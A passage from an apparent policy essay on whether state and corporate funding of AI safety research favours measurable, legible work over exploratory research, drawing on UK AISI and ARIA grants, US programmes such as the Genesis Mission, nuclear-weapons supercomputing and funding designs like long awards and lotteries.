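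The delay makes the field less secure. The biomedical evidence suggested that confidence in renewal may matter more than the length of the first grant. A researcher with a 12-month award and no second round in sight has to start looking for another funder well before an uncertain idea has had time to work. The delay does not show that officials disliked the first round's results, since many of the projects were still under way.

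The institute also runs narrower grants, described in UK AISI's *Grants*. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and requires grantees to report progress against performance metrics. Another programme supports 20 projects on how AI affects society and its infrastructure. Some are practical, such as preventing AI from working out a person's location from a photograph. But UK AISI also lists a theme that sounds exploratory, on how AI agents might come to compete or collude when no designer intended it. So readers can't tell how open-ended the research is from an official heading such as "security" or "systemic safety".

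### Safeguarded AI and its certificates

A second British programme, Safeguarded AI, was built around a more definite idea of how to make AI safe. It aims to provide a mathematical guarantee for an AI system that controls something important. ARIA, an agency partly modelled on DARPA, has put £59 million into the programme.

Suppose a neural network helps run a power grid. Researchers first write a world model, a set of equations for how the grid behaves, including its random failures. They then write a specification, such as "the chance of a blackout must stay below one in a thousand". The last piece is a proof certificate, a computer-checkable argument that the network meets the specification in that world model.

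One of ARIA's projects works on a type of certificate called a supermartingale. It is a function V that gives every state of the grid a number of zero or more, and at least 1 to every state in which there is a blackout. On average, the number must never rise from one moment to the next:

expected V(next state) ≤ V(current state)

The chance that a blackout ever happens is then at most V(starting state). If V starts at 0.0008, that chance is at most 0.08 percent. A higher chance would mean that the average had risen above 0.0008, which would break the rule. The checker only has to confirm these conditions and doesn't have to analyze the neural network.

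This safety result would be extremely legible, but it would hold only inside the world model. If the model's equations leave out floods, the certificate doesn't cover them. Nobody knows how to write a world model that covers everything a general-purpose AI might do, which is one reason the research is uncertain.

ARIA first had to fund the mathematics. It asked its theory teams to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write the world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended output as a single definition about as long as a dissertation. A promise like this leaves room for exploration, because ARIA could specify the kind of document and its rough length without knowing what it would contain.

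### Why ARIA dropped its machine-learning strand

A separate strand, with £18 million for its main phase, was meant to fund a team to develop AI systems that could use these mathematical tools. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

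For a year, Dalrymple had seen each new frontier model exceed his expectations, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He came to expect that AI companies would soon build many of the capabilities he needed anyway. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not considered that option, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

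Whether this was sensible depends mostly on the forecast. As an invented example, suppose the strand would have been worth £60 million if companies did not develop the same capabilities, and nothing if they did. Spending £18 million on it would then be worthwhile only if the chance of companies developing them was below 70 percent. The forecast has held up fairly well so far, since METR's time horizons have kept rising steeply. But those time horizons cover mainly software tasks and do not measure how well AI systems write world models.

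The episode can be read as a success for flexible management. ARIA changed course because of new information, without waiting for a team to miss a milestone. If Dalrymple had been judged on whether he appointed a team by the end of the year, he would have had a strong incentive to appoint one. His surprise also shows how strongly a schedule can influence decisions, since even a director with unusual freedom had assumed that he must finish the selection process. METR's capability figures prompted the change and helped a safety funder avoid paying for something that companies might build anyway, which is a point in favour of measurement.

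A less favourable reading is that ARIA retreated to work it could demonstrate. Dalrymple's leading idea for showing the value of the mathematical tools was now a formally verified firewall, one with a proof that its software meets its specification. It would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. He said he turned to information technology partly for faster feedback, because he expected AI to change society sooner and wanted results in time. By September 2026, the programme's stated goal was to use AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and its open funding was for cybersecurity. A secure firewall is valuable whether the attacker is a person or an AI, and it is much easier to show to a minister than a theory of safe AI, but it does little to explain a model's goals.

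The record of theory projects fits either reading. Of the first 18 that ARIA listed in September 2026, 11 were active and 7 were closed. One of the closed projects, on a mathematical theory of how learning systems behave, addressed AI safety more directly than most of the others. ARIA does not explain the closures, and some projects may have reached their planned end.

Two facts weaken the claim that ARIA gave up exploration. It cancelled machine-learning development rather than its most speculative theory, and it now wants to apply its mathematical toolkit more widely, to software, hardware, groups of AI agents and even informal knowledge. Dalrymple may have been right to stop the machine-learning work but still have chosen its replacement partly because a firewall makes a good demonstration. To tell how much of the change was a correction and how much was a retreat from exploration, one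 would need to know how much ARIA spent on theory before and after November 2025, and whether it refused to extend any of the closed projects.

### American programmes

The US National Science Foundation announced a dedicated $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023, two years before Britain launched the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy and the charity Good Ventures paid for part of it. A learning-enabled system is any system with a component that learns from data, such as a drone that has learned to avoid obstacles.

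The foundation's call for proposals anticipated some of the criticism in *Safetywashing*. It excluded projects that would increase safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. It also acknowledged that testing a system from the outside may fail to reveal unexpected behaviour, and invited work on interpreting the internal logic of models. But it required applicants to specify a system's safety guarantees clearly and precisely, and to support them with rigorous evidence. That requirement would be easier to meet for someone who wants to keep a drone inside a safe corridor than for an interpretability researcher who does not yet know what could go wrong inside a language model.

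The first awards, made in late 2023, totalled $10.9 million across 11 projects. Several dealt with physical systems and control, including one on power systems that face conditions unlike those in their training data. Another, at Harvard, took a theoretical view of generative AI safety in the near and long term. By the rule used for the British grants, the power systems project is closer to well specified and the Harvard project is closer to exploratory. Peer reviewers and university researchers may have favoured control problems because they already had good mathematical methods for them, so the mix is not clear evidence of pressure from officials.

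The US defence research agency DARPA funded interpretability earlier, through its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017 and paid teams to build systems that could explain their decisions to users. The teams ran experiments in which people worked with an AI system, with or without explanations, and measured how well they understood it and performed their tasks. These experiments gave DARPA quantifiable results. The risk is that an explanation can help people complete a task, or increase their trust, without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

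In July 2025 the Trump administration made interpretability a stated priority. *America's AI Action Plan* acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output. It recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, working with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. It also asked for the next national AI research strategy to prioritise these subjects. Their inclusion suggests that the government was interested in more than building larger models.

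The plan did not attach a budget to any of this, so it is evidence only of what the government intended to fund. The White House now asks agencies for their shares of basic and applied research, but these will not reveal the amount spent either, because an interpretability project could fall under either label. Finding the amount would require adding up individual grants and deciding how to count one that, for example, spends a third of its money on interpretability and the rest on making a robot more reliable.

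### Testing models and understanding them

Governments can also fund safety testing. Testers find out what a model does, such as whether it will help someone attack a computer network, while interpretability researchers try to find out why. Testing is usually easier to plan because a government knows which model it wants to test and can ask for a report before the model's release.

US figures allow a rough comparison between government funding for AI testing and for safety research. For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme planned to spend about the same amount per year, partly from charitable donations. These figures do not suggest that testing crowded out research. The comparison is rough because the institute also wrote guidance and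 did some research. Only part of the grant programme concerned the internal workings of models, so the figure for interpretability alone would be much smaller.

Britain's government work is harder to divide into testing and alignment research because AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, does both. The two can also help each other. For example, testers can find odd behaviour that interpretability researchers then investigate.

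An international comparison published in November 2026 shows what happens when someone tries to score all of this at once. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sponsored the study. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assess 24 countries on 22 indicators and place each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D. One indicator covers safety research. To reach tier S, a country needs four things:

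1. a national research institution or dedicated research programme
2. dedicated government funding
3. an official method for assessing or classifying AI risks
4. a safety research report from the government or a national institution since 2024

Tier A requires the institution or programme, the report, and either the funding or the method. Eleven of the 24 countries reached one of these two tiers.

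Each item is scored only as present or absent, so a £27 million fund counts the same as one a hundredth of its size, and a report counts the same whether or not it discovers anything. A country that publishes a classification of AI risks can reach tier B even if it funds no research. But a country that funds research and has none of the other three items falls to tier C if its universities publish papers, unless the assessors treat the funding as a dedicated research programme. None of the criteria covers whether the research is exploratory.

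More countries reached the top two tiers for safety research than for red teaming, evaluation and auditing, where fewer than 40 percent (at most nine countries) did. This difference may reflect the indicators' requirements more than a government preference for research over testing. To reach tier A for testing, a country must have published evaluation results for whole systems or agents, whereas for research it can qualify with an institution, a method and a report.

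Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh have sensible reasons for this approach. They wanted to assess how ready countries are to govern AI, not how good their science is, and they needed evidence that anyone could verify in 24 countries. They warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking, but the scores could still influence governments if ministers begin to cite them. The cheapest way for a government to improve its position would be to name an institute and publish a report, neither of which requires it to fund uncertain experiments. The comparison came out only in November, so it is too early to tell whether any government will respond this way.

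### What would show bias

A list of funded projects cannot establish legibility bias because it omits rejected proposals. Suppose that 400 of the Alignment Project's 800 applications were exploratory and 400 were well specified, and that it funded 20 of the exploratory ones and 40 of the well-specified ones. The success rates would be 5 and 10 percent, which looks like bias. But if independent experts judged all 400 well-specified proposals worth funding and only 200 of the exploratory ones, the success rate among good proposals would be 10 percent in both groups, and the apparent bias would disappear.

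UK AISI has the records for such a study. It could remove the applicants' names, ask one group of outside experts to classify the proposals and another to estimate their value, and compare the results with its own decisions. It could also follow the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not receive a grant, much as the evaluators of the NIH's Pioneer Award followed the finalists. If the exploratory proposals it rejected later led to better work than the well-specified ones it accepted, that would suggest it had undervalued the exploratory ones. But the experts might share the reviewers' dislike of novelty, so AISI would need to check their estimates against what the research eventually produced.

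Even complete records would omit the projects that nobody proposed. A researcher told to promise clear, tangible outputs may submit her safest idea or not apply at all. To measure this, a funder could randomly send researchers one of two calls for proposals. One would require expected outcomes, and the other only a question and a reason to think it important. If the second call attracted more exploratory proposals of similar quality, the wording of the first would be discouraging them.

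Data on renewals is also missing. A funder may be willing to start uncertain projects but continue only those with good numbers. It would help to know whether a team that reported a careful failure was as likely to be renewed as one that reported a modest success. The first round alone is too small to answer this confidently. If 30 projects were exploratory and 30 well specified, and the fund renewed 12 of the first group and 18 of the second, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 10% of the time. Combining records from several rounds or countries would give a clearer answer.

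The comparison also has to include capability research, because a general bias against exploration would affect uncertain proposals for new computer chips too. Showing that the bias hurts safety research in particular would require evidence that officials treat an uncertain alignment project worse than an equally uncertain and equally promising capability project. Neither the British nor the American awards provide that comparison.

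## Would a state-run project favour large training runs more than a company?

No government runs a developer that competes with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to build the most capable general models, so nobody can compare a state project with a private one directly. The nearest evidence comes from governments that bought very large computers for other purposes, and from how companies have treated their own safety research. Neither fully matches a state AI project, which would have a weapons laboratory's overseers and an AI company's technology.

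A state can also control AI development without owning it. It could sign contracts for particular systems, station inspectors in a company's offices as American regulators do at nuclear power plants, or require approval for large training runs. It could appoint directors and executives, as the US government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, or merge the companies' AI teams into one agency. A complete takeover looks least likely in the United States, because some developers belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion.

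These forms of state involvement would change researchers' incentives in different ways. A company working under a government contract would still need customers, so its managers would have to meet the state's milestones and compete with rivals. Inspectors might hardly affect what researchers study. A project would depend on a yearly budget instead of sales only if the government both paid for and directed it, and legibility bias in the state matters most there.

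### Supercomputers for nuclear weapons

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, but its weapons laboratories still had to assess whether the ageing weapons would work. In 1995 the Department of Energy started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to replace the tests with simulations. Its main target was a computer that could perform 100 trillion operations a second (100 teraflops) by 2004.

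Planners chose that speed because they estimated that a useful three-dimensional simulation of a whole weapon would need about that much. They chose the date because designers who had taken part in real tests were approaching retirement, and the laboratories wanted them to judge the simulations before they left.

| Machine | Laboratory | Target (teraflops) | Approximate peak speed | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
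| Red | Sandia | 1 | 1.8 | 1997 |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos | 3 | 3 | 1998 |
| White | Livermore | 10 | 12 | 2000 |
| Q | Los Alamos | 30 | 20 | 2003 |
| Purple | Livermore | 100 | 100 | 2005 |

The programme reached its main target about a year late. A government can evidently hold to a hardware goal for a decade, through changes of president and Congress. The goal was easy to explain, and officials could announce a new figure with each machine.

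But peak speed was a poor guide to how much science a machine could do. In 2003 Fabrizio Petrini and colleagues at Los Alamos found that an important program ran on Q at about half the speed they had predicted. Small housekeeping tasks in the operating system kept interrupting individual processors, and thousands of other processors had to wait for the interrupted ones to catch up. The researchers rearranged those tasks and nearly doubled the program's speed without adding hardware. Users of that program gained about as much as they would have from a second supercomputer, but Q's official peak speed stayed the same.

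### Checking the simulations

From the late 1990s, ASCI had a separate programme to check whether the simulations were right. It covered verification (checking that a simulation solves its equations correctly) and validation (comparing the results with experiments to see whether those were the right equations). The laboratories had records from about 1,000 nuclear tests and could run new experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

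For about a decade, the department also funded research centres at five universities. The centres worked on unclassified problems that needed similar methods, such as exploding stars at the University of Chicago and accidental fires at the University of Utah. Outsiders could read and criticise the results, which was impossible for the weapons simulations.

In the early 2000s the laboratories began to judge weapons by a ratio that gave this checking a direct use:

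confidence ratio = margin / uncertainty

The margin is the gap between a part's expected performance and the minimum required. Suppose a simulation predicts a performance of 120 and the weapon needs 100, so the margin is 20. If the uncertainty is 10, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, which is comfortable. A validation team then compares the simulation with old tests and finds that the uncertainty is 25. The ratio falls to 0.8, and the laboratory can no longer be confident that the part will work. A larger computer helps only if it reduces the uncertainty. The validation team's finding makes the laboratory's figures worse, but the people responsible for the weapon need to know it.

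ASCI therefore supports both sides of the argument. It set its best-known goal in teraflops, and the Energy Department later reported the programme's efficiency as cost per teraflops. In 1999 Congress's audit office complained that the department tracked the roughly $5 billion programme so poorly that its progress was hard to assess. But ASCI also paid people for years to find mistakes in its own simulations.

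The directors of the weapons laboratories had to sign a yearly assessment of the weapons, so they had reason to pay for work that made simulations trustworthy as well as fast. A state AI project would have a similar reason to pay for understanding its models only if someone had to certify them, as some proposed safeguards would require. Certifying models would also be harder than certifying weapons, because weapons scientists had well-tested physics and a clear idea of what a working weapon does, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a model will do in a situation they haven't tried.

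### The Genesis Mission's deadlines

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States now has to a state AI project. *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and puts the Department of Energy in charge of a platform combining supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Scientists will use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to build agents that test hypotheses. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*) that people forget "it's AI for something", meaning science and engineering. The mission is not an attempt to build a better general model than the companies have.

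The order came with a schedule:

| Deadline | Days after the order | The department's task |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | 60 | List at least 20 national challenges for the mission |
| February 22 | 90 | Identify the available computers, storage and networks |
| March 24 | 120 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| July 22 | 240 | Review laboratories where AI could direct robotic experiments |
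| August 21 | 270 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

The department could meet the first four deadlines by producing documents. The last required a working system, but the order did not define the "initial operating capability" the department had to show.

The department showed a video of the platform at a summit in Washington on July 22, a month before the final deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the video followed several delays and that some of the audience were disappointed that it was not live. In the video, a researcher could choose an AI model and start working without waiting for a purchase. One laboratory official was proudest of the single sign-on, which had been a technical and administrative problem. That is useful to scientists, but it is an output. It is also unclear whether the video was the formal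 demonstration the order required.

Deadlines remain central to how the U.S. Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) describes a "national milestone cadence" for work on the mission's challenges, intended to cut the time to a solution from years to months.

### What Genesis measures

The Energy Department must report to the president every year on six subjects: the platform's status, its links with the laboratories, its users, the research results, its partnerships and any further help it needs. The order names measurable advances, publications and prototypes as examples of results. The six subjects do not include whether researchers understand how the mission's AI models work, or whether its agents behave safely. The order has many security requirements, but these concern matters such as cyberattacks and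 unauthorised access to data.

The challenges are similar. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced 26 of them in February and said it had selected each for its potential to deliver measurable benefits. *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets goals for AI to at least halve the time it takes to deploy nuclear reactors, cut their operating costs by more than 50 percent, and make decisions about the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster.

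Safety and understanding appear in the 26 descriptions as means to other ends. The nuclear energy challenge calls for "explainable" AI, and a challenge on designing materials calls for systems people can interpret. One on emergency response to nuclear threats includes trying to make the system fail and requiring human approval. No challenge is about understanding AI models or keeping them under control. The list had grown to 33 by July. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) describes additions such as designing weapons components with AI agents and searching decades of space data.

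This omission is weaker evidence of legibility bias than it first appears. The administration's AI Action Plan had already named DARPA to lead on interpretability, so the administration may have divided the work. The mission's consortium of companies, laboratories and charities also has a working group on checking that models are valid and reliable, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*. The list also includes open-ended science. One challenge, for which nobody could write an honest schedule, is to connect all the evidence in physics "from quarks to the cosmos", which the department hopes will help explain dark matter.

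The omission would matter more if the mission began to train general models or gave its agents control of dangerous equipment. The reporting system would then leave out the most important safety results. Officials could add them, and the order requires officials to revise the list of challenges every year.

The mission's broadest goal is also less precise than it seems. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7.2 percent a year. But the announcement does not define productivity. If officials count papers per dollar, an AI system that helps scientists write more papers would bring them closer to the goal even if the papers contained nothing new.

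### Britain's target for computing power

Some governments set targets for computing power itself. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second.

The government measures capacity in "AI exaFLOPS", which count the quick, low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use. Isambard-AI, the machine in Bristol that provides nearly all of the original 21 AI exaFLOPS, manages only about 0.2 exaFLOPS on the high-precision test that supercomputer centres traditionally use to compare machines. Both figures are correct, but a minister will naturally prefer the AI figure because it is about a hundred times larger.

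A target of this kind need not harm safety research. Academic interpretability researchers often lack the chips to study large models, and in 2023 the government promised its new AI safety body priority access to the machines. But the target covers only the total amount of computing power, so the government could reach 420 exaFLOPS whether it gave safety researchers half of the machines' time or none. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if someone published how the time was divided, and even then they could not tell whether a project was exploratory.

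### What companies have reason to fund

Companies are not subject to performance laws, but their investors also want evidence of progress. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that investors put large sums into training because more data and computing power reliably produce more capable models. A developer can therefore promise investors a return on a larger training run with some confidence, but not on research into what the model has learned.

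Another long-standing reason for economists to expect companies to neglect exploratory research is that rivals can use the results. Suppose a project on detecting deception in AI models costs $10 million and would be worth $6 million to each of five developers. The total benefit is $30 million, so a government that counts the benefit to all five would see a net gain of $20 million. But a developer that paid for the project alone would lose $4 million. Trout thinks such spillovers, together with high upfront costs, are probably causing companies to undersupply exploratory safety research.

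Competition can encourage safety work that improves a product. If a $10 million project to stop a model from inventing facts would bring in $15 million from new customers, the company will pay for it without outside help. Trout accepts that market pressure encourages a good deal of such work, but he expects companies to neglect rare disasters, because preventing something that has never happened wins few customers.

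Trout's evidence that companies actually neglect safety is weaker than his theory. He cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. The survey records opinions, not how much companies spend or what they spend it on. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, though he says the company did not fund the article. He concedes that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI, so his remedy would leave out some of the most exploratory research.

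### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Because many papers have authors from several institutions, the researchers credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

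By this count, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12 percent of the universities', contrary to what the argument about spillovers might suggest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each received far more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities did.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when people use the models, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own products. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws attention away from harm that is already happening. Many alignment researchers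 would disagree with the second criticism.

Strauss and colleagues' categories are poorly suited to the question of legibility. They define alignment as the training that developers do after a model's basic training, such as rewarding answers that people prefer. This training makes a model easier to sell as well as safer, and developers can score it, so there could be many alignment papers but very little exploration. Strauss and colleagues also found papers on high-stakes problems by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, so they will have missed papers that used other words.

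Published papers are an incomplete record of a company's research. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because it was withholding research from competitors. If it withholds more research on capabilities than on safety, its published papers will make it look more devoted to safety than it is.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. To protect this long-term safety research, OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

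Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never provided the promised amount. OpenAI said it would continue the research by spreading it across the company. Trout counts the episode as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks.

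OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, even if the company had kept it. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team would get 20 units, or 5 a year for four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, it would use 800 in the fourth. The team's share of annual use would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent with the promise intact. Promising a fixed share of each year's computing power would have avoided this.

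Governments abandon such promises too. British ministers announced a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026, but it did not open. A legislature can at least write a commitment into law so that officials cannot drop it without the legislature's consent, whereas OpenAI's managers could change their minds without asking anyone outside the company.

### Google DeepMind's change of approach

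When Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted practical tests in December 2025, it also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

The team had other reasons besides slow progress. The existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that had become most important, such as long chains of reasoning and the actions of agents in complicated settings. Meanwhile, models had become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour directly instead of guessing at it from much simpler systems. The researchers also thought that interpretability work could easily feel like progress but lead nowhere, and that a test with a clear result made it harder to fool themselves.

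They still recommend exploratory projects that begin with curiosity, provided that the researchers start somewhere likely to be useful, set a time limit and then test whatever they find. They also recommend trying the simplest method first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing complicated tools only when that fails. This is sensible advice after the disappointment with sparse autoencoders.

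The change still shows that researchers can move towards measurable work without pressure from a state. It could be a correction rather than a bias, because the team was trying to find out whether its methods worked and had evidence that some did not. Because the researchers read their own test results, they can also investigate a misleading score, find the mistake in the method and write a better test. A budget official given the same score in an annual report would probably have to accept it.

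Commercial pressure may have contributed too. The team works for a company that sells access to its models, and a cheap way to detect harmful requests helps both the company and the public. The researchers' explanation is scientific, and nothing in the episode contradicts it, but people don't always know what influenced them.

### What a state could add

On this evidence, a state-run project would probably favour large training runs about as strongly as a company does, but for different reasons. A company wants to sell a model before its rivals do. A state project would need no customers, so it could keep a finished model unreleased for a year while researchers studied it. A company that did this would lose a year of sales and might lose its investors. Trout notes that some AI start-ups spend far more than they earn, and that falling behind probably worries them more than a rare accident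 does.

A state can also pay for things that every researcher can use. As part of the Genesis Mission, the US National Science Foundation is investing more than $400 million in 20 sites for experiments and $100 million in data that scientists can use with AI. No single company would have much reason to give these away. The Energy Department has also made 278 awards, totalling $250 million, to teams from 342 institutions. The largest is $60 million for nuclear energy. If the total includes that award, the others average a little under $700,000. Grants of that size would suit exploratory research on AI models well, though these are for the mission's own challenges.

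### Yearly budgets

The state's supposed patience depends on funding from its legislature. Gil calls the Genesis Mission a "decade-long endeavor", but it needs new funding every year. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for the mission's work across three of the department's offices. In late November the department was operating under a temporary funding law due to expire on December 11.

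Manso's model of exploration gives an idea of how much such uncertainty matters. Take a ten-year project, a known method that succeeds half the time each year, and a constant chance s that the project's funding survives from one year to the next. The number of years a researcher can expect to be funded is

D = 1 + s + s² + … + s⁹

and a new method is worth trying for one year if its chance of working is above 1 / (D + 1).

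| Chance of surviving each year | Expected years of funding | Chance of working that a new method needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 9% |
| 90% | 6.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 4.5 | 18% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% |

A project planned for ten years but with a one-in-five chance of losing its funding each year therefore needs ideas twice as promising as a secure project does. The same arithmetic applies to a team inside a company, such as the superalignment team, which had a four-year plan but lasted about ten months. Neither state nor investor ownership guarantees secure funding (a high s), but a state can provide it when it considers the work essential, as it has for decades at the weapons laboratories.

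A shrinking budget may also change what managers protect. A director who expects $1.2 billion and gets less than half has to cut something before the next hearing in Congress. The platform and the supercomputers are easy to show to visitors, and Gil says he has been giving demonstrations to lawmakers. An interpretability group that had spent the year on a failed idea would be easier to cut. This is still a prediction, because the mission has not published figures showing which work it reduced.

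### Secrecy and national races

Secrecy would remove much of the state's advantage in funding shared knowledge. In the earlier example, a project on detecting deception was worth $30 million because five developers could use the result. If the government classified the result and used it only in its own project, the benefit would fall to $6 million, the same as for a single company and less than the $10 million cost.

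Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that simpler methods matched sparse autoencoders, and other groups reached the same conclusion because they could test the idea on openly available models. In a classified project, a weak method could survive for years if the few people allowed to examine it had all helped to develop it. ASCI's unclassified university centres offer a partial solution, since outsiders can test a method on a harmless problem before insiders use it on a secret one. Some secrecy is justified, however, because a detailed account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers. A company has to keep that secret as well.

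Governments also have a separate reason to compare AI efforts by size. The order that created the Genesis Mission begins by describing a race for global dominance in AI. Politicians who see AI as a race need a way to tell who is ahead, and computing power and benchmark scores are the easiest figures to compare across borders. A rival government's progress in understanding its models would be much harder to see and also less alarming. Companies compare themselves on the same figures, but their customers eventually find out whether a product works, and no similar test applies to an official's claim that the nation leads in exaFLOPS.

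A single national project could reduce racing among a country's developers, because they would no longer have to beat one another to market. It would also leave researchers with fewer sources of support. When DARPA and the National Science Foundation both turned down David Patterson's proposal in the early 2000s, three companies paid for his laboratory instead. If one agency employed all the leading developers' researchers and controlled most of the large computers, a scientist whose idea it rejected might have nobody else to ask.

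## Which funding designs protect research without yearly results?

A scientist who depends on one agency needs it to keep funding her through years without results. To make this possible, some funders have judged the work less often or changed what counts as a result, and others have taken part of the funding decision away from officials. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from outside AI, because no funder appears to have run a controlled trial of them on safety research.

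### Long awards to people

A funder can choose a researcher instead of a project, support her for five years or more, and let her change direction. Officials may still prefer measurable work, but she rarely has to satisfy them, so their preference influences her research less. This weakens the third link in the claim, between rewards and research. The Howard Hughes investigators did well on such terms, but the institute had picked them for their promise, which may explain some of their success.

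In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham surveyed academics about how hypothetical grants of random sizes and lengths would change their research. Tenured professors said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks, but professors without tenure did not, and most of the effects were small. The academics would also give up very little money for extra time. Survey answers may not match behavior, but a five-year award probably does less for a young researcher who also has to worry about keeping her job.

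Long awards also leave less room for newcomers, which matters in a field as young as alignment, where some of the best candidates may not have started yet. At £300,000 a year, a five-year award costs £1.5 million, so the £27 million that paid for 60 British alignment projects would support 18 people. If the fund kept supporting 18 people and renewed 80 percent of awards, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, about seven places would open in ten years.

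### Milestones that record what was learned

A funder that wants yearly reports can set milestones that ask for an answer to a question instead of a performance gain. A team can miss "Improve detection of harmful requests by 10 percent", but it can meet "Find out whether dictionary entries detect harmful requests better than a linear probe" with either answer. Google DeepMind's disappointing result with sparse autoencoders would have counted as a success under the second milestone. This kind of milestone weakens the first link because it makes exploratory work easier to report. It also gives researchers early feedback and lets a reviewer notice when a group has stopped trying.

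The nearest evidence comes from Registered Reports, a format in which a scientific journal reviews the question and method before the researchers have results and promises to publish whatever they find. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The first hypothesis held up in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but in only 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for ideas they doubt. Even so, many more negative results appear when publication does not depend on success. Whether a funder could get the same effect with grants is still debated.

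If a milestone accepts negative results, a team can test a method carelessly for a week, report that it failed and collect the next payment. A specialist has to check whether the test was fair, so these milestones still need the expert reviewers whose independence the National Academies worried about. Such milestones also suit the later stages of a project better than its unplanned first months.

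### Lotteries among sound proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject proposals with serious faults, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Officials therefore cannot favour the sound proposals with the tidiest lists of deliverables. This breaks the second link, between measurement and managers' decisions, but only when proposals are selected.

Suppose 40 equally good proposals compete for 10 grants. Half are exploratory and half are well specified, and reviewers score the exploratory ones one point too low. If each proposal has one reviewer, and scores are otherwise normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, about 7 of the 10 winners will be well specified. With four independent reviewers per proposal, about 8 will be, because averaging the scores reduces the random variation that helped some exploratory proposals win. A lottery would fund five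 of each on average.

New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in 2020, and 63 percent of those who replied found the lottery acceptable for these grants. Only 40 percent favoured it for other kinds of grant, and most respondents said that it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The British Academy began a trial of a similar lottery for small grants in 2022 and reported that the winners came from a wider range of backgrounds and universities.

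Neither result shows that lotteries lead to better discoveries. But a lottery makes that question easier to study, because funding is assigned by chance among the sound proposals. A funder could compare the later work of applicants who won and those who lost, without the selection problem that weakens the Howard Hughes study.

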